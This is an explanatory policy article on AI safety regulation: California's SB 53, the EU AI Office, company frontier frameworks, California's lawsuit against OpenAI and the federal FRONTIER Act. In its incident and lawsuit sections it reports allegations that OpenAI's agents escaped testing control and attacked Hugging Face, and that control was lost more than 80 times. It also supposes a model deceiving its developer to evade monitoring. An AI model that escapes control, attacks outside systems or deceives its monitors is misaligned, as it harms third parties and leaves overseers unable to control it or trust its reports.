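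EU officials have more power to investigate for themselves than California's SB 53 gives state officials. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). SB 53 doesn't give California's attorney general any power to test models.

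California's incident reporting rules also have a large gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report to the state within 15 days when its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident could still have qualified on other grounds, for example if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But to get early warning of catastrophes, the state should probably require companies to report every serious loss of control, even when nobody is hurt.

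### What companies still decide

The most important decision left to companies is where to set their thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophe in terms of deaths, injuries and damage, but it doesn't specify how much a model can help someone build a weapon before the model needs stronger safeguards. So OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon can keep their different thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said of SB 53: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

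Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Before the law, a company that went back on an inconvenient promise risked only some of its reputation. Now, if a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model, it risks a fine of up to $1 million if it skips the tests once. If it had written that outside experts "may" test new models, it would not risk a fine. Companies must justify material changes to their frameworks, which makes a firm promise harder to weaken later, but they can write a vague framework from the start.

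The EU code leaves similar choices to providers. They must justify some decisions, such as how much risk they accept, but have room to decide what counts as an adequate justification.

When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it avoids underestimating a dangerous model. A developer that counted refusals as failures would get lower scores from the same behavior, and a regulator comparing the two companies could easily miss the reason. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgments and require them to report each judgment. Officials could then compare and challenge these decisions without setting a fixed standard.

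### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for the new rules. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by a model and loss of control. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework.

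The legal documents are stricter than the voluntary ones in some respects, such as how OpenAI defines severe harm. But a stricter document improves safety only if the people testing and releasing models use it.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by not following its new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had committed to assigning new models a tier for each kind of risk but published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instead assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that its newer framework explains how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

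OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it followed this part of its framework, but it would still have to explain why the tiers don't appear in the summaries of results that SB 53 requires it to publish. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken the framework. Either way, the company's practice looks decoupled from the legal document. Its safety staff apparently worked from the older framework, while the company pointed regulators to the newer one. OpenAI did not neglect testing altogether, since the older framework led it to classify Astra's cyber abilities as "critical" and strengthen its monitoring.

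If a court agreed that OpenAI had committed three violations, the fines would come to at most $3 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, the finding would probably matter more than the money.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first major case against OpenAI over its safety practices arose from the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026. At the end of September, his office said it had subpoenaed OpenAI and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

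The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the public that it tested such models under strict control. The complaint alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of failing to follow its own policies and obstructing the investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

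The laws named at the top of the complaint are California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. The older laws give the state an advantage, because SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines when a company violates its framework, whereas in this case the state is also asking for court orders that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

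California has therefore begun enforcement, but it isn't clear that the new law, SB 53, is the main basis for it. The state could have accused OpenAI of misleading the public without SB 53. However, the law requires large developers to publish detailed commitments, which gives the state more statements to compare with their conduct.

Enforcement in the EU is at an earlier stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and investigating and fining a provider will normally take much longer than a few months.

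Bonta's complaint treats OpenAI's safety policies as promises the company may have broken, whereas the judges Edelman studied treated company policies as evidence of good conduct. The court could still defer to OpenAI's policies by accepting its published frameworks as proof of reasonable care without asking whether the testing environment could contain the models. SB 53 doesn't require that deference. It explicitly leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so a company can follow its framework perfectly and still lose a lawsuit.

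### Expertise and self-interest

Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach, which they call "trust but verify". Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Officials then check the developers' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. If legislators had written a detailed test for dangerous models into law in 2025, it might already be out of date.

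This approach is also fast. California's legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and passed it within nine months. The law took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Developers would probably have needed a longer grace period for a requirement they had never tried to meet.

Legislators should soon start to get evidence they can use in writing later rules. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Another state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. But if few incidents meet the law's narrow definition, legislators may learn less from the summaries than they hoped.

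Critics say that companies have in effect written their own rules. The history in California and New York partly supports this, since stricter proposals failed in both states and the laws that passed were closer to what the leading developers already did. But a law that only required every large developer to match the leaders' existing practice could still improve the weakest companies, and SB 53 also added duties that the leaders had not adopted.

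The people who advise on these laws often have close ties to the companies. The report by Ziosi and colleagues discloses that one of its contributors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the state office that receives incident reports. Few people understand both frontier AI and public policy, so some movement between advisory, company and government jobs is hard to avoid, but it makes independent checks more important.

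So far, companies have received a good deal of trust while the means of verification are still weak. California doesn't require outside audits, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. In Edelman's cases, judges scrutinized employers' procedures too little and deferred to them more often as the procedures became familiar. AI regulators could do the same if frameworks become so normal that regulators stop asking whether they work.

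### What companies want next

Developers are now proposing the next set of rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023, so the company's views may have changed.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks | State or federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that could block dangerous models | Independent assessors, with random assignment | Opposes federal pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal |
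| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing center, with no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on pre-emption |
| Microsoft | Government licenses for releasing models and for training data centers | Testing as part of licensing | Has criticized the current patchwork of rules |
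| Meta | No review before release, but early government access to partly trained models | No mention of outside audits | Focuses on cooperation with the federal government |

The companies disagree most over who should be able to stop a release. Anthropic and Microsoft would give a public body that power. Google's plan leaves the final decision much closer to the developer, and Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

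Several proposals resemble what the company behind them already does or has reason to prefer. Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices. Google's proposed audits would start with whether a company followed its own process, which is what the company can most easily control. As with DuPont and CFCs, a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal bad. Lawmakers can learn more from comparing the proposals than from adopting any one of them, because a company often leaves out what it would find hardest to do.

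### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would apply the same legal ideas to frontier developers nationally. In the text on LegiScan, its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. It also uses California's wording in requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Developers would still identify their own thresholds. A practice that Anthropic began voluntarily in 2023 could become national law after several states adopted it.

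But the bill would change more than SB 53 did:

- **Minimum requirements.** A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could no longer write them as loosely as they liked.
- **Incident reports.** Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report it after they had good reason to believe it had happened.
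- **Daily fines.** Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, at up to $1 million a day. A breach that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million.
- **Review of the framework itself.** The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. It would report at least every six months.

The last provision addresses the main weakness of laws that only hold companies to their own rules. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A reviewer could lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. That would give the reviewer a commercial reason to look for problems, which TÜV lacked when it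 certified PIP's breast implants.

The standard that reviewers would apply is still vague. Under the bill, a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A hypothetical model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble. Developers also know the most about their models' likely benefits and have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

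Federal pre-emption of state laws could matter as much as any of these duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who both later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption before introducing the bill in July, but they still want uniform national standards to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls a patchwork of state regulations. The bill would still let state attorneys general take part in enforcement by opting in to receive incident reports and sue developers that break the transparency and reporting rules.

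A single strong federal law would be simpler for companies and would protect people in every state. But if Congress weakened the new duties and kept the pre-emption, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now. States would also lose some of their freedom to try different rules, which let Illinois require audits that California had left out.

Companies can't count on a federal AI law arriving soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in two committees. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
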